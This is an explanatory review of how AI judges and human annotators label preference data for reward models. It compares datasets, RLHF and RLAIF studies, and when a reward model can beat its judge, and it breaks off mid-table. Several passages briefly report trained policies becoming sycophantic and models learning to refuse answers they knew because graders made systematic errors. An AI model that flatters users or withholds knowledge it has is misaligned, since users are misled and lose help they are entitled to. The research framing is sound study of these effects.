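Ai2 used a newer judge for Olmo 3, a family of open models from 2025. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data. GPT-4.1 picked the winners and losers for 125,000 pairs from responses by 23 open models. Another 125,000 pairs needed no judge, because Ai2 paired a strong model's response with a weaker model's and assumed the strong model's was better. The remaining 10,000 pairs covered conversations with several turns, which UltraFeedback lacks.

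HelpSteer2 is a human-labeled alternative from NVIDIA. Its annotators rated each response on several aspects, using a five-point scale. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), they also chose one of seven options for which of two responses was better and by how much, and explained their choice. NVIDIA collected both kinds of label on the same responses to allow a fair comparison between reward models trained on ratings and those trained on preferences.

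| Dataset | Size | Labeler | Label format |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 pairs from 63,967 prompts | GPT-4 | 1–5 on four aspects, 1–10 overall, written reasons |
| Nectar | 3.8 million pairs from 183,000 prompts | GPT-4 | Ranking of seven responses |
| Olmo 3, judged pairs | 125,000 pairs | GPT-4.1 | Winner and loser |
| HelpSteer2 | About 10,000 pairs | People | Five-point ratings, then a seven-option preference with a reason |

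HelpSteer2, the human-labeled dataset, is by far the smallest, but it has the clearest license for companies. CC-BY-4.0 allows commercial use as long as users give credit. Cui and colleagues released UltraFeedback under the permissive MIT license, but OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models, so a company that trains on GPT-4's labels may still take a legal risk. Zhu and colleagues released Nectar for noncommercial use only.

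Djuhera and colleagues found that training on UltraFeedback raised a Llama policy's average score across 14 benchmarks by 1.3 points and a Qwen policy's by 1.8, while training on HelpSteer raised them by 0.4 and 0.5. This doesn't show that GPT-4's labels were better than HelpSteer's human labels, because HelpSteer is also much smaller, and an AI judge rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse, compared with less than 25% of UltraFeedback's.

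### Choices that shape the labels

The datasets differ in whether the judge sees the responses together. Scoring them together lets the judge compare them and apply one standard, but their order can affect the scores, and a mediocre response may look better next to three bad ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps UltraFeedback's four aspects but has the judge score each response separately. This removes order effects, but the judge may be stricter with one response than with another because it can't compare them directly.

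Cui and colleagues ran the main test of whether four aspect scores work better than one overall score. They trained UltraRM once on the average of the aspect scores and once on the overall score from the critique, adding the same set of about 410,000 human-labeled pairs both times. The version trained on averages was 1.1 points more accurate on four human-labeled test sets, but about three quarters of that gain came from one of them. It also isn't clear that scoring separate aspects caused the gain, because GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it scored the aspects but only one at a time when it wrote the critiques. The critique scores may also still have included the faulty 10s that Argilla found.

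Scoring aspects separately does have two practical advantages. The average of four scores from 1 to 5 can take 17 different values, compared with 10 for the critique score, so it should produce fewer ties. Developers can also change the weights of the aspects later without running the judge again. For example, doubling the weight of truthfulness would break the tie between B and C in C's favor.

There is less agreement about how to treat small score gaps. The Zephyr version records any gap, however small, as a win, while UltraRM's margin makes small gaps count for less. Devine kept only prompts on which the repeated rankings were consistent. In five of six languages, a policy trained on the most consistent half of his data did at least as well as one trained on all of it, though GPT-4 also judged that comparison.

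Ai2 widened the quality gap in Olmo 3's preference data by pairing good responses with clearly worse ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that the difference between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. However, this approach was less effective than a varied preference mix in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026). Pairs from one strong and one weak model improved a small Qwen model by 0.55 points on average across five combinations, while the varied mix made for OLMo 2 improved it by 3.18. GPT-4.1 judged only half of Olmo 3's pairs, and training on that half alone produced a policy that was sycophantic less often than training on the unjudged half alone.

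These results come from policies trained directly on the pairs, and pairs with large quality gaps may be less suitable for training reward models. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model has to choose among responses from the same policy, which are often similar in quality. A reward model trained only on pairs with an obvious winner may not be able to tell these responses apart.

### What the datasets are used for in 2026

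Researchers now use UltraFeedback mostly as a common dataset for testing training methods. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an October overview, still lists it among the field's preference datasets. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the Zephyr version of UltraFeedback to test a method for handling wrong labels, and adds a sample of 60,000 Nectar pairs to see whether the results generalize. The researchers deliberately swapped the winner and loser in up to 30% of pairs. Their "0%" condition leaves the original labels unchanged, so it already contains GPT-4's mistakes.

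Developers also reuse parts of UltraFeedback without its labels. Olmo 3's preference data for its reasoning models includes 32,778 UltraFeedback prompts with new responses. Argilla has packaged the judging step as software, so anyone can apply the same kind of grading prompt to new responses with a different judge.

The old GPT-4 labels are weakest on the tasks where judges have improved most. Reasoning models such as o3-mini did far better on JudgeBench than GPT-4o, which is newer than the GPT-4 that labeled UltraFeedback. A current judge would probably correct many labels on math, code and factual questions. It may change fewer labels on matters of taste, where newer judges don't consistently agree with people more than GPT-4 did. At Lambert's price of under a cent per label, relabeling the whole Zephyr version would cost about $600 at most.

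The responses in these datasets are a bigger problem than the labels, because relabeling with a newer judge can't improve them. They come from models from 2023 or earlier, and even the best are much worse than what a current policy writes. A reward model trained on them is least reliable when it scores a current policy's responses, because they are unlike any it has seen.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compared reward models trained on UltraFeedback's original response pairs with others trained on newly selected pairs. On RewardBench 2, where the model has to score one good response above several bad ones, the original pairs led to 58.5% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for new pairs chosen at random and 57.7% for new pairs chosen by UltraFeedback's own method. The differences are small, but they suggest that newer data isn't automatically better and that developers also need to choose carefully which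 responses to compare.

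## Which labels give the better reward model when people decide

The fairest way to compare human and AI labels is to train one reward model on each, using the same prompts and responses, and then have people compare the resulting policies. Two early studies did this and reached different conclusions. Lee and colleagues found that AI labels worked about as well as human labels on two tasks and better on a third. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that human labels worked better. The result may depend on whether the people who judge the policies also labeled the training data.

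### Equal policies from unequal reward models

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs of responses. The human labels came with existing datasets, which contained about 92,000 pairs of summaries and over 40,000 training pairs for each kind of dialogue. PaLM 2 Large supplied the AI labels. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an RLHF policy with the human-labeled reward model and an RLAIF policy with the AI-labeled one. Both reward models and both policies started from versions of PaLM 2 Extra Small.

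Raters evaluated about 2,000 instances, each with one prompt and responses from several policies. Three raters ranked each set of responses without ties. For harmlessness, they instead marked each response as harmful or harmless, because many responses were equally safe.

The table lists the reward models' accuracy on held-out human labels, given earlier, alongside the raters' verdicts. For summaries and helpfulness, the policy columns show how often raters preferred the policy to its starting model. For harmlessness, they show the share of the policy's responses that raters marked harmless, which was 64% for the starting model. Figures in parentheses are corrected for length.

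| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | RLHF policy | RLAIF policy | RLAIF preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% (61%) | 71% (59%) | 50% (47%) |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% (61%) | 63% (61%) | 52% (50%) |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% (78%) | 88% (91%) | – |

The reward model trained on human labels was more accurate than the one trained on AI labels on every task, but the policy trained with it was never clearly better and was clearly worse on harmlessness.

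The length correction matters because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, about 164 and 161 characters on average compared with 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression,

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(a + b\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the length of response A divided by the length of response B. The corrected figure is the model's prediction at $\rho = 1$. For the RLAIF summaries, the drop from 71% to 59% implies that each extra 10% of length was worth very roughly five percentage points. The correction treats all of that as bias, although a longer summary may really cover more of the post. Either way, it lowers both policies' results by similar amounts.

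### How close the tie is

Raters had no statistically significant preference between the RLHF and RLAIF policies on summaries or helpfulness, but a small difference could have gone undetected. If each comparison used 500 of the 2,000 instances, the margin of error would be up to about four points, so the true preference for RLAIF summaries could be anywhere from 46% to 54%.

Win rates also varied between rating sessions. A policy trained on the same kind of AI labels beat the starting model 71% of the time in the main comparison and 67% in another. After the length correction, those rates were 59% and 63%, so corrected differences of two or three points are too small to interpret.

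Lee and colleagues also read the summaries themselves. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age the post never mentioned, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Annotators ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy wrote which, and the differences between the policies weren't significant.

The harmlessness result is much larger than the noise, but it measures only one quality. A policy that refused every request would score 100% and be useless as an assistant. The result is good evidence that AI labels can teach a policy to avoid harmful responses, but weaker evidence that people would prefer that policy overall.

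### Why the more accurate reward model had no advantage

One explanation is that the human training labels and the test labels came from the same source. The people who later rated the policies were presumably different people, and may not have shared the annotators' habits.

Suppose such a habit decides the label on 10% of the test pairs, and a reward model that has learned it gets 90% of those pairs right while one that hasn't gets 50%. The first model's overall accuracy would then be four percentage points higher, but new raters who don't share the habit would see no benefit. That gap would account for most of the difference on summaries and about half of the difference on helpfulness.

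Another explanation is that accuracy had little effect on the policies in this range. Lee and colleagues also trained a summarization policy with labels from PaLM 2 Extra Small, a judge no larger than the policy.

| Source of summary labels | Reward model accuracy | Preferred to the starting model | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
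| Annotators | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |

A thirteen-point advantage in reward model accuracy led to a five-point gain with raters, or two points after the correction. In the two-prompt comparison described earlier, the more accurate reward model even produced the worse policy. A reward model can make few mistakes on ordinary pairs and still overrate the responses the policy learns to write.

But accuracy predicted success better in a larger test. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They built preference pairs from each model's scores and used direct preference optimization to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models.

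Of the measures that Frick and colleagues tried, accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes best predicted how users would rate the policies. The correlation in their data was about 0.7, but with only nine reward models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Some reward models were clear exceptions. OffsetBias predicted 59.1% of the votes correctly, slightly fewer than a rule that always picks the longer response, yet it produced the fourth-best policy. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B predicted 62.4% correctly, but its policy did no better than the unmodified model.

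The two studies are compatible if a reward model's accuracy matters most when the test labels come from the people who will judge the policy. Frick and colleagues took both the test labels and the policy judgments from users of the same website, while Lee and colleagues took them from two different groups.

AI labels may also be more consistent. A judge applies the same written instructions to every pair, while annotators interpret instructions differently and get tired. This could explain the harmlessness result. The human-labeled reward model was least accurate on that task, possibly because the annotators' labels were unusually noisy, though the task may also just be harder for a small model. Lee and colleagues didn't directly test whether noisy labels were the cause, but Dubois and colleagues measured how consistent their labelers were.

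### AlpacaFarm and the value of consistency

AlpacaFarm is a set of tools for testing training methods cheaply, with simulated annotators in place of people. To check the simulation, Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers to label 10,000 pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They also obtained two sets of AI labels for training.

One set of labels came from GPT-4 with a single prompt. The other came from 13 simulated annotators, built from several OpenAI models and a range of prompts. Dubois and colleagues randomly flipped 25% of the simulated annotators' labels to make them as inconsistent as human labels.

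A reward model and a policy were trained on each set. Crowdworkers then compared each policy's responses to 805 instructions with responses from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The last column shows how often a new label differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Training labels | Preferred to Davinci003 | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 50% | 0.10 |
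| 13 simulated annotators with random flips | 43% | 0.43 |
| None (starting model) | 44% | – |

Human labels produced a policy with a win rate five points higher than GPT-4's labels did. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead is probably real but not certain. Human labels did better even though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did, 65% of the time compared with 66%.

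The consistent AI labels did better than the noisy ones by seven points. Random flips make a preference harder to learn from 10,000 pairs, even though they don't change which response the labels favor on average. For example, a response that wins 90% of the time before the flips still wins 70% of the time after them. The two sets of labels also came from different models and prompts, so the flips may not explain the whole gap.

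Consistency can't explain the overall result, though, because the crowdworkers were more than three times as inconsistent as GPT-4 and their labels still produced the best policy. Their labels must have contained something useful that GPT-4's lacked.

The crowdworkers' own preferences are the most likely explanation for why human labels did better in Dubois and colleagues' experiment. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 people and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' labels more than 70% of the time. They describe using one group of crowdworkers for both labeling and evaluation, so the human-labeled reward model was trained on the preferences of the people who would grade its policy. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the human labels had no such advantage, and the policies trained with human and AI labels tied.

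This explanation is untested. The studies also differ in their judges, tasks, base models and number of pairs, and a stronger or weaker judge alone could have changed the result. Response length may also have mattered, since the crowdworkers liked longer responses and preference training more than doubled the average length.

(The simulated annotators did succeed at the job Dubois and colleagues built them for. The ranking of methods trained and evaluated in simulation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human data. Labels can be good enough to choose a training method and still be poor for training the final model.)

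Both studies gave each labeler the same number of pairs, but a developer with a fixed budget can afford far more AI labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67 at 2023 prices, so about eleven AI labels cost as much as one human label. Neither study tested whether the extra labels would make up for a difference in quality.

### Human labels help most on familiar ground

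Results for UltraRM, the reward model built on UltraFeedback, fit the idea that reward models learn the preferences of particular groups from human labels. Cui and colleagues trained one version only on GPT-4's labels and another on those labels plus human-labeled pairs, then tested both on four sets of human labels.

| Test set | UltraFeedback only | Human-labeled pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful dialogues | 66.7% | 71.0% |
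| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Average | 66.8% | 71.0% |

The added pairs raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 points on the first three test sets, which came from the same sources as the pairs. Neither version trained on WebGPT, a set of answers to questions that a model researched with a web browser, and the added pairs made almost no difference to accuracy there.

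The added data included new prompts and responses as well as human labels, so part of the gain may come from training on text similar to the test text. Lee and colleagues' accuracy results suggest that the labels also matter. Their two reward models were trained on the same text, but the one trained on human labels was 2.4 to 8.2 points more accurate on held-out labels from the same source as its training labels.

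The WebGPT row may be the most relevant to a developer, because public human labels rarely come from the developer's own users. On this unfamiliar source, GPT-4's labels alone did just as well. Trained on those labels alone, UltraRM also beat the best other open reward model in the comparison by 2.5 points on WebGPT. But these figures measure accuracy, and nobody judged policies trained with the different versions.

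### Using the judge without a reward model

A reward model distilled from an AI judge can lose some of the judge's ability to evaluate responses. Lee and colleagues tested this with direct RLAIF, which uses the judge's ratings as the reward. Their judge was PaLM 2 Extra Small.

In 60% of comparisons, or 56% after correcting for length, raters preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from the distilled version, whose reward model had learned from the same judge's labels. Against the starting model, direct RLAIF won 74% of the time and the distilled version 68%. On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the starting model 66% of the time, even though that same model was also the judge.

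Lee and colleagues offer two reasons for the gain. A trained reward model may capture the judge's preferences imprecisely, and a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change. The format of the judgments may also contribute. The reward model learned from comparisons, in which this small judge had a strong position bias, while a judge that rates one response at a time can't have that bias. The advantage might therefore be smaller with a large judge, but they didn't use one for direct rewards.

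In a second experiment with a large judge, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, had the policy write two responses at each training step. PaLM 2 Large chose the better one, and direct preference optimization immediately updated the policy. Raters then picked the best of four summaries.

| Training method | Picked as best |
|---|---|
| Direct optimization, live AI labels | 58% |
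| Direct optimization, fixed human labels | 7% |
| RLHF | 6% |
| RLAIF | 3% |
| Tie | 26% |

The winning policy had labels for its own current responses, while the fixed human labels covered responses from other models or from earlier in training. RLAIF used the same AI judge and came last, so AI labels alone don't explain the win.

The training algorithm contributed too. When Guo and colleagues kept their algorithm but replaced the live judge with the RLAIF reward model, the resulting policy beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with the live-judge policy. However, another AI model, Gemini Pro, was the judge in both tests.

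The live-judge policy also wrote much longer responses, which people tend to prefer, although raters still scored it higher when Guo and colleagues compared responses of similar length. It learned from more labels too, since the judge had labeled about 256,000 pairs after 2,000 training steps, nearly three times the number in the human-labeled summary dataset.

Even a weak live judge was useful. When PaLM 2 Extra Small chose the winners, raters gave the policy's summaries an average of 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for RLHF and 3.46 for direct optimization on human labels. AI judges may be most useful in practice because they can label the policy's current outputs at every step, which would be extremely expensive to pay people to do.

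### Prompted judges against trained reward models

If an AI judge can supply rewards itself, whether a reward model is worth training seems to depend on how closely new responses resemble the training data.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared a prompted Llama 3.1 8B with reward models trained from the same model. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the prompted judge matched the labels 67.8% of the time when it reasoned first and 52.3% when it didn't, while the trained reward models reached 73–74%. On RewardBench, which none of these models had been trained on, the trained models' advantage nearly disappeared. The best model trained without written reasoning scored 78.9% and the prompted judge 77.8%.

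The contrast was sharper with UltraInteract, a dataset of math, code and logic problems. Trained reward models matched about 94% of its held-out labels, while the prompted judge matched 68.8%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the prompted judge scored 76.6%. No model trained without written reasoning scored above 70.8%, and the standard Bradley-Terry reward model did worse than guessing.

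Mahan and colleagues got most of both advantages by training the judge itself. They had it write many explanations for each pair, then trained it to favor those that led to the labeled winner. The trained judge scored 73.9% on UltraFeedback and 81.9% on RewardBench.

Mahan and colleagues present their method as a way to match human preferences, but these results include no comparison with reward models trained on human labels. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so a high score on UltraFeedback's held-out pairs means agreement with GPT-4. The results show that a fitted reward model can be excellent on pairs like those it was trained on and poor on others, which supports Lee and colleagues' explanation of why direct rewards helped.

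Frick and colleagues tested judges and reward models against people's choices in 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons, leaving out ties. They also built pairs of one right and one wrong answer to questions from math, coding and other benchmarks. The table shows the judges' results with the better of two prompts.

| Scorer | Matches users' votes | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.7% | – |
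| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 67.3% | 68% |
| Athene-RM-70B, reward model | 66.6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 66.5% | 63% |
| Athene-RM-8B, reward model | 64.6% | 62% |
| Starling-RM-34B, reward model | 62.9% | – |
| Always the longer response | 59.8% | 46% |

The best judge and the best reward model scored about a point apart on users' votes. The scores were low partly because the responses came from 20 strong chatbots and were often close in quality. Starling-RM-34B, the larger of the two Nectar reward models, had scored 80.7% in its developers' test.

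Switching prompts lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 66.5% to 62.8%, a bigger difference than the gap between the top judge and the top reward model. A reward model is also much cheaper to run than a large judge, so near-equal accuracy is a good result for it. But the reward models differ in size, base model and training data, so we can't tell from their ranking which kind of label is better.

### Newer judges, but few human verdicts

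The two direct comparisons used the 2023 versions of PaLM 2 Large and GPT-4 as judges. Current judges would probably give better labels where correctness matters, but perhaps not on matters of taste.

Controlled tests that combine stronger AI judges, both kinds of label and human raters seem to be rare, and recent studies usually include only some of these. A 2025 study by He and colleagues compared direct AI rewards with a reward model trained on human preferences, but used GPT-4-Turbo to judge the resulting policies. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* used GPT-4o mini to score summaries. For its sentiment task, it simulated AI labels by flipping 40% of the correct labels at random, so the simulated labels lack the recurring errors of a real judge.

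*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared its reward models with human judgments on an internal test set. Agreement ranged from 71.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter version to 81.2% for one with 8 billion. However, people and AI judges worked together to produce the training labels, and AI judges scored the benchmarks used to test policies trained with these reward models.

Human checks of finished policies also tend to be small. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) ran a blind comparison of a trained policy and its starting model. By majority vote, the human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the starting model in 8.7%. The majority vote of four AI judges also favored the trained policy, by 63.3% to 13.3%, but people declared many more ties. The annotators were not experts, and the comparison did not include a policy trained on human labels.

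A new controlled comparison need not be expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human labels and $242 for each human evaluation of a policy. For a few thousand dollars plus computing costs, researchers could repeat their experiment with a current AI judge and have both the annotators who provided the labels and people who had labeled nothing rate the policies. If the policy trained on human labels won only among the annotators, its advantage would come from matching their tastes.

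## Whether a reward model can become better than the judge that labeled its data

A reward model can become more accurate than the AI judge that labeled its data if the judge's errors are mostly random. Random errors on similar pairs tend to cancel out during training, but systematic errors push the scores in the same direction, so the reward model learns them. A judge's error rate can therefore matter less than whether its errors follow a pattern.

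### A judge that is right 75% of the time

Suppose every pair has a truly better response, and an idealized judge picks it 75% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model is trained on a great many pairs of every kind and fits the judge's labels as well as possible.

If all the judge's errors are random, it has a 75% chance of being right on each pair. The loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts a 75% chance that the better response wins, which fixes the gap $\Delta$ between the two scores:

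$$\sigma(\Delta) = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10.$$

This gap is smaller because a quarter of the reward model's labels were wrong, but it is still positive on every pair, so the reward model orders every pair correctly.

Now suppose the judge always picks the worse response on a recognizable quarter of the pairs, such as those where the worse response sounds more confident. Training on more data makes the reward model repeat this mistake more consistently, so its accuracy stays at 75%.

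In a mixed case, the judge is always wrong on 10% of pairs and randomly wrong on one in six of the others, which lowers its accuracy by another 15 points, to 75%. On those other pairs, the fitted gap is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ in the right direction, so the reward model can reach 90% accuracy.

A pattern in the judge's errors harms the reward model even if the judge doesn't follow it every time. If the judge picks the worse response 60% of the time on some kind of pair, the reward model learns to score the worse response higher in every such pair.

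| Errors of a judge with 75% accuracy | Best accuracy for the reward model |
|---|---|
| All random | 100% |
| 15 points random, 10 points systematic | 90% |
| Wrong 60% of the time on a fifth of pairs, randomly wrong on the rest | 80% |
| All systematic | 75% |

In the third row, the reward model beats its judge by five points overall, but its accuracy on the difficult fifth falls from 40% to zero.

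Averaging out a judge's errors also takes data. If a reward model effectively takes a majority vote over similar pairs, and the judge is right 75% of the time, the vote is right 90% of the time with five pairs and 95% with nine. If the judge is right only 55% of the time, the vote needs roughly 270 pairs to reach 95%.

Whether an error counts as random depends on what information the reward model receives. Position bias is predictable in the judge, but a reward model scores each response alone, without information about the order in which the judge read them. If developers randomize that order, position bias acts like random error. A judge's preference for long responses remains a systematic error because the reward model can detect length from the text.

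### The formal argument and its assumptions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMAAA*, give a short general version of this argument. A teacher labels each example correctly with probability $p > 0.5$, and a student outputs a probability $S$ that the correct label applies. The expected cross-entropy loss is

$$-p\log S - (1-p)\log(1-S),$$

which is lowest at $S = p$. Since $p$ is above one half, a student that picks the more probable label is always correct. For a reward model, $S$ is $\sigma(\Delta)$, which gives the gap of $\ln 3$ above.

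The argument assumes that the teacher is equally accurate on every example and that the student can represent any function and has enough data to reach the minimum. Zhang and colleagues call it a toy case. Real error rates are uneven, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that labelers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Uneven error rates break the argument only on the kinds of pair where the judge is right less than half the time.

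The proof is weaker in its treatment of randomness. It assumes the teacher draws its label by chance, but a judge run without random sampling always gives the same pair the same label. Zhang and colleagues reply that such errors are still statistically random across examples. However, a student that can represent any function could lower its loss by memorizing every label, including the errors. A real reward model can beat its judge only if something, such as its size or training time, keeps it from memorizing the labels, or if the errors it memorizes don't affect how it scores new pairs.

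Zhang and colleagues also found that students can beat their teachers in practice. ChatGPT labeled 500 examples for each of three tasks, which involved finding names in text or classifying relationships between people. Small models trained on these labels averaged 79.2 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false answers, while ChatGPT averaged 75.3. Averaging out errors can't fully explain this gain, because the students beat ChatGPT on average only when it labeled the examples on which their predictions were least certain. With randomly chosen examples, they also averaged 75.3. The method also used 100 human-labeled examples, and a model trained on those alone averaged 75.1.

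### Errors with and without a pattern

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested both kinds of error in a controlled experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The graders rewarded the models directly instead of labeling data for a reward model, so the results apply here only by analogy.

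To study errors without a pattern, the researchers built a grader that accepted a wrong answer whenever a number computed from the question and answer fell in an arbitrary 35% of the range. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of a model's wrong answers to the training questions, so the models had memorized which wrong answers it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, the rate expected by chance, so the memorization did not carry over.

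Systematic errors in a judge's labels can make the trained model withhold answers it knows. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of countries that no longer exist, all of which Llama 3.1 8B already answered correctly. When a grader accepted all twelve answers, the trained model refused to name 5% of the other such capitals it had known. When the researchers changed only those twelve verdicts to rejections, it refused to name 90%. Grading by majority vote of five AI judges led to a similar refusal rate because the judges doubted the same answers.

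The models also refused more often than the graders' rejections justified. A stricter grader that rejected four of the twelve answers raised refusals from 31% to 85%. Answering these questions still earned 0.67 on average, more than "I don't know", so by the averaging argument the model should have kept answering. A judge may therefore mislead a reward model about some kind of pair even if it mislabels no more than half of those pairs.

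Correct verdicts on single answers generalized to new questions no better than random mistakes did. On those questions, using a grader that knew the right answers led to about one extra corrected answer in a hundred. If the same is true of reward models, thousands of correct verdicts on math problems may teach them little about whether the next solution is right.

### What a single score adds

A judge that compares responses in pairs can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Because a reward model gives each response a single score, fitting it to the judge's labels removes these cycles and can correct some of the judge's mistakes.

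Suppose A is the best of three responses and C the worst. The judge gives sensible soft labels for A versus B and B versus C but slightly favors C over A. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit all three labels are about 0.34 for A, 0 for B and −0.34 for C.

| Pair | Judge's label | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 58% |
| B over C | 80% | 58% |
| A over C | 45% | 67% |

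The two correct labels outweigh the wrong one, so the reward model ranks all three pairs correctly, though with less confidence on two of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* likewise describes the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly circular.

This benefit is smaller for UltraFeedback, whose pairs come from scores, and Nectar, whose pairs come from rankings, because neither contains cycles among the responses to one prompt. Real preferences can also be circular. If three equal groups of people rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single score for each response can't represent this cycle, but a judge comparing pairs could.

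### Reward models compared with their own labels

Lee and colleagues report both how often their AI labels agreed with annotators and how often the resulting reward models did.

| Task and labels | Agreement of the labels | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, PaLM 2 Large, plain prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Summaries, PaLM 2 Large, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% |
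| Summaries, PaLM 2 Extra Small | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| Helpful dialogue, PaLM 2 Large | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue, PaLM 2 Large | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The reward model scored higher than its labels in two cases and lower in three, but the two columns were measured on different pairs. The label figures come from a sample of the training data, which for summaries included only the annotators' confident choices. The researchers measured reward model accuracy on held-out pairs and mention no such filter for them. If the held-out summaries included close calls, the reward models were tested on harder pairs, and the two gains are more impressive than they look. The dialogue tests had no confidence filter, but they contained at most about 2,000 pairs, so drops of one or two points could be due to chance.

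The different test pairs don't explain why the better summary labels produced the worse reward model. One possible reason is that written reasoning pushed the judge's soft labels close to 0 or 1, as it did for GPT-4o in another study, so the labels no longer distinguished close calls from clear ones. Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

Soft labels may also explain why the reward model trained on the weakest judge's labels gained the most. PaLM 2 Extra Small often chose by position, so averaging its answers across both orders would have left many labels close to 0.5. A label of 0.51 counts as a full vote in the agreement rate but as almost a tie in training. Such guesses can therefore lower the judge's score while barely pushing the reward model toward either response.

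### Skywork's reward model and its judges

The best evidence that a reward model can beat a group of strong judges comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The paper combined all the language models used for labeling into one judge, which sampled each model repeatedly and pooled the verdicts. It then compared this judge with its best reward model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Basis of its labels | Reward model | Combined judges |
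|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Semi-automatic, checked by hand | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | Varies by category | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | Votes by Chatbot Arena users | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| RMB | GPT-4 ratings, checked by people | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | Small errors added to responses | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| PPE Correctness | Known answers | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| JudgeBench | Known answers | 83.4 | 87.8 |
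| Average | | 88.6 | 86.0 |

The reward model did worse than the judge on the two benchmarks built from questions with known answers. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that knowledge of single answers barely transfers. A judge can work through a new problem before giving a verdict, but this kind of reward model must score it in a single pass.

The overall win is also narrow. The reward model that beat the judges was an experimental version trained on 26 million selected pairs plus discarded pairs with the winner and loser swapped. The standard version, trained on the selected pairs alone, averaged 85.8, about the same as the judges.

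The judges had human help when they labeled the training data. Working alone, AI judges matched human-verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human curation and similar human-labeled examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. The reward model therefore beat the judges working alone, but may not have beaten the labels it learned from. When the researchers removed the human guidance from an earlier version of the process, reward model scores leveled off at 74–75, compared with 83 for the guided version, so at least part of the extra accuracy came from people.

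### Taking more from the judge than its verdicts

A label of "A is better" contains very little of what a judge can say about two responses. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model learns more if the judge also provides other information. The judge was GPT-4o, and the reward model started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The study used 10,000 prompts and added three kinds of information to the usual verdicts.

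First, the judge scored both responses, and the training loss pushed the reward model to reproduce the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\big[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big] - \big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the judge's score. With the standard loss, any increase in the winner's lead helps, but here a lead that is too large costs as much as one that is too small.

Second, the judge turned the losing response into a good one with as few changes as possible. In one example, a response gives the wrong index for the last item of a Python list, and the rewrite changes only the index. The two versions have nearly the same length and style, so the reward model can't use either to tell them apart. Finally, the reward model continued to train on ordinary text prediction, using the judge's own responses, to preserve its general knowledge of language.

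| Training signal | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
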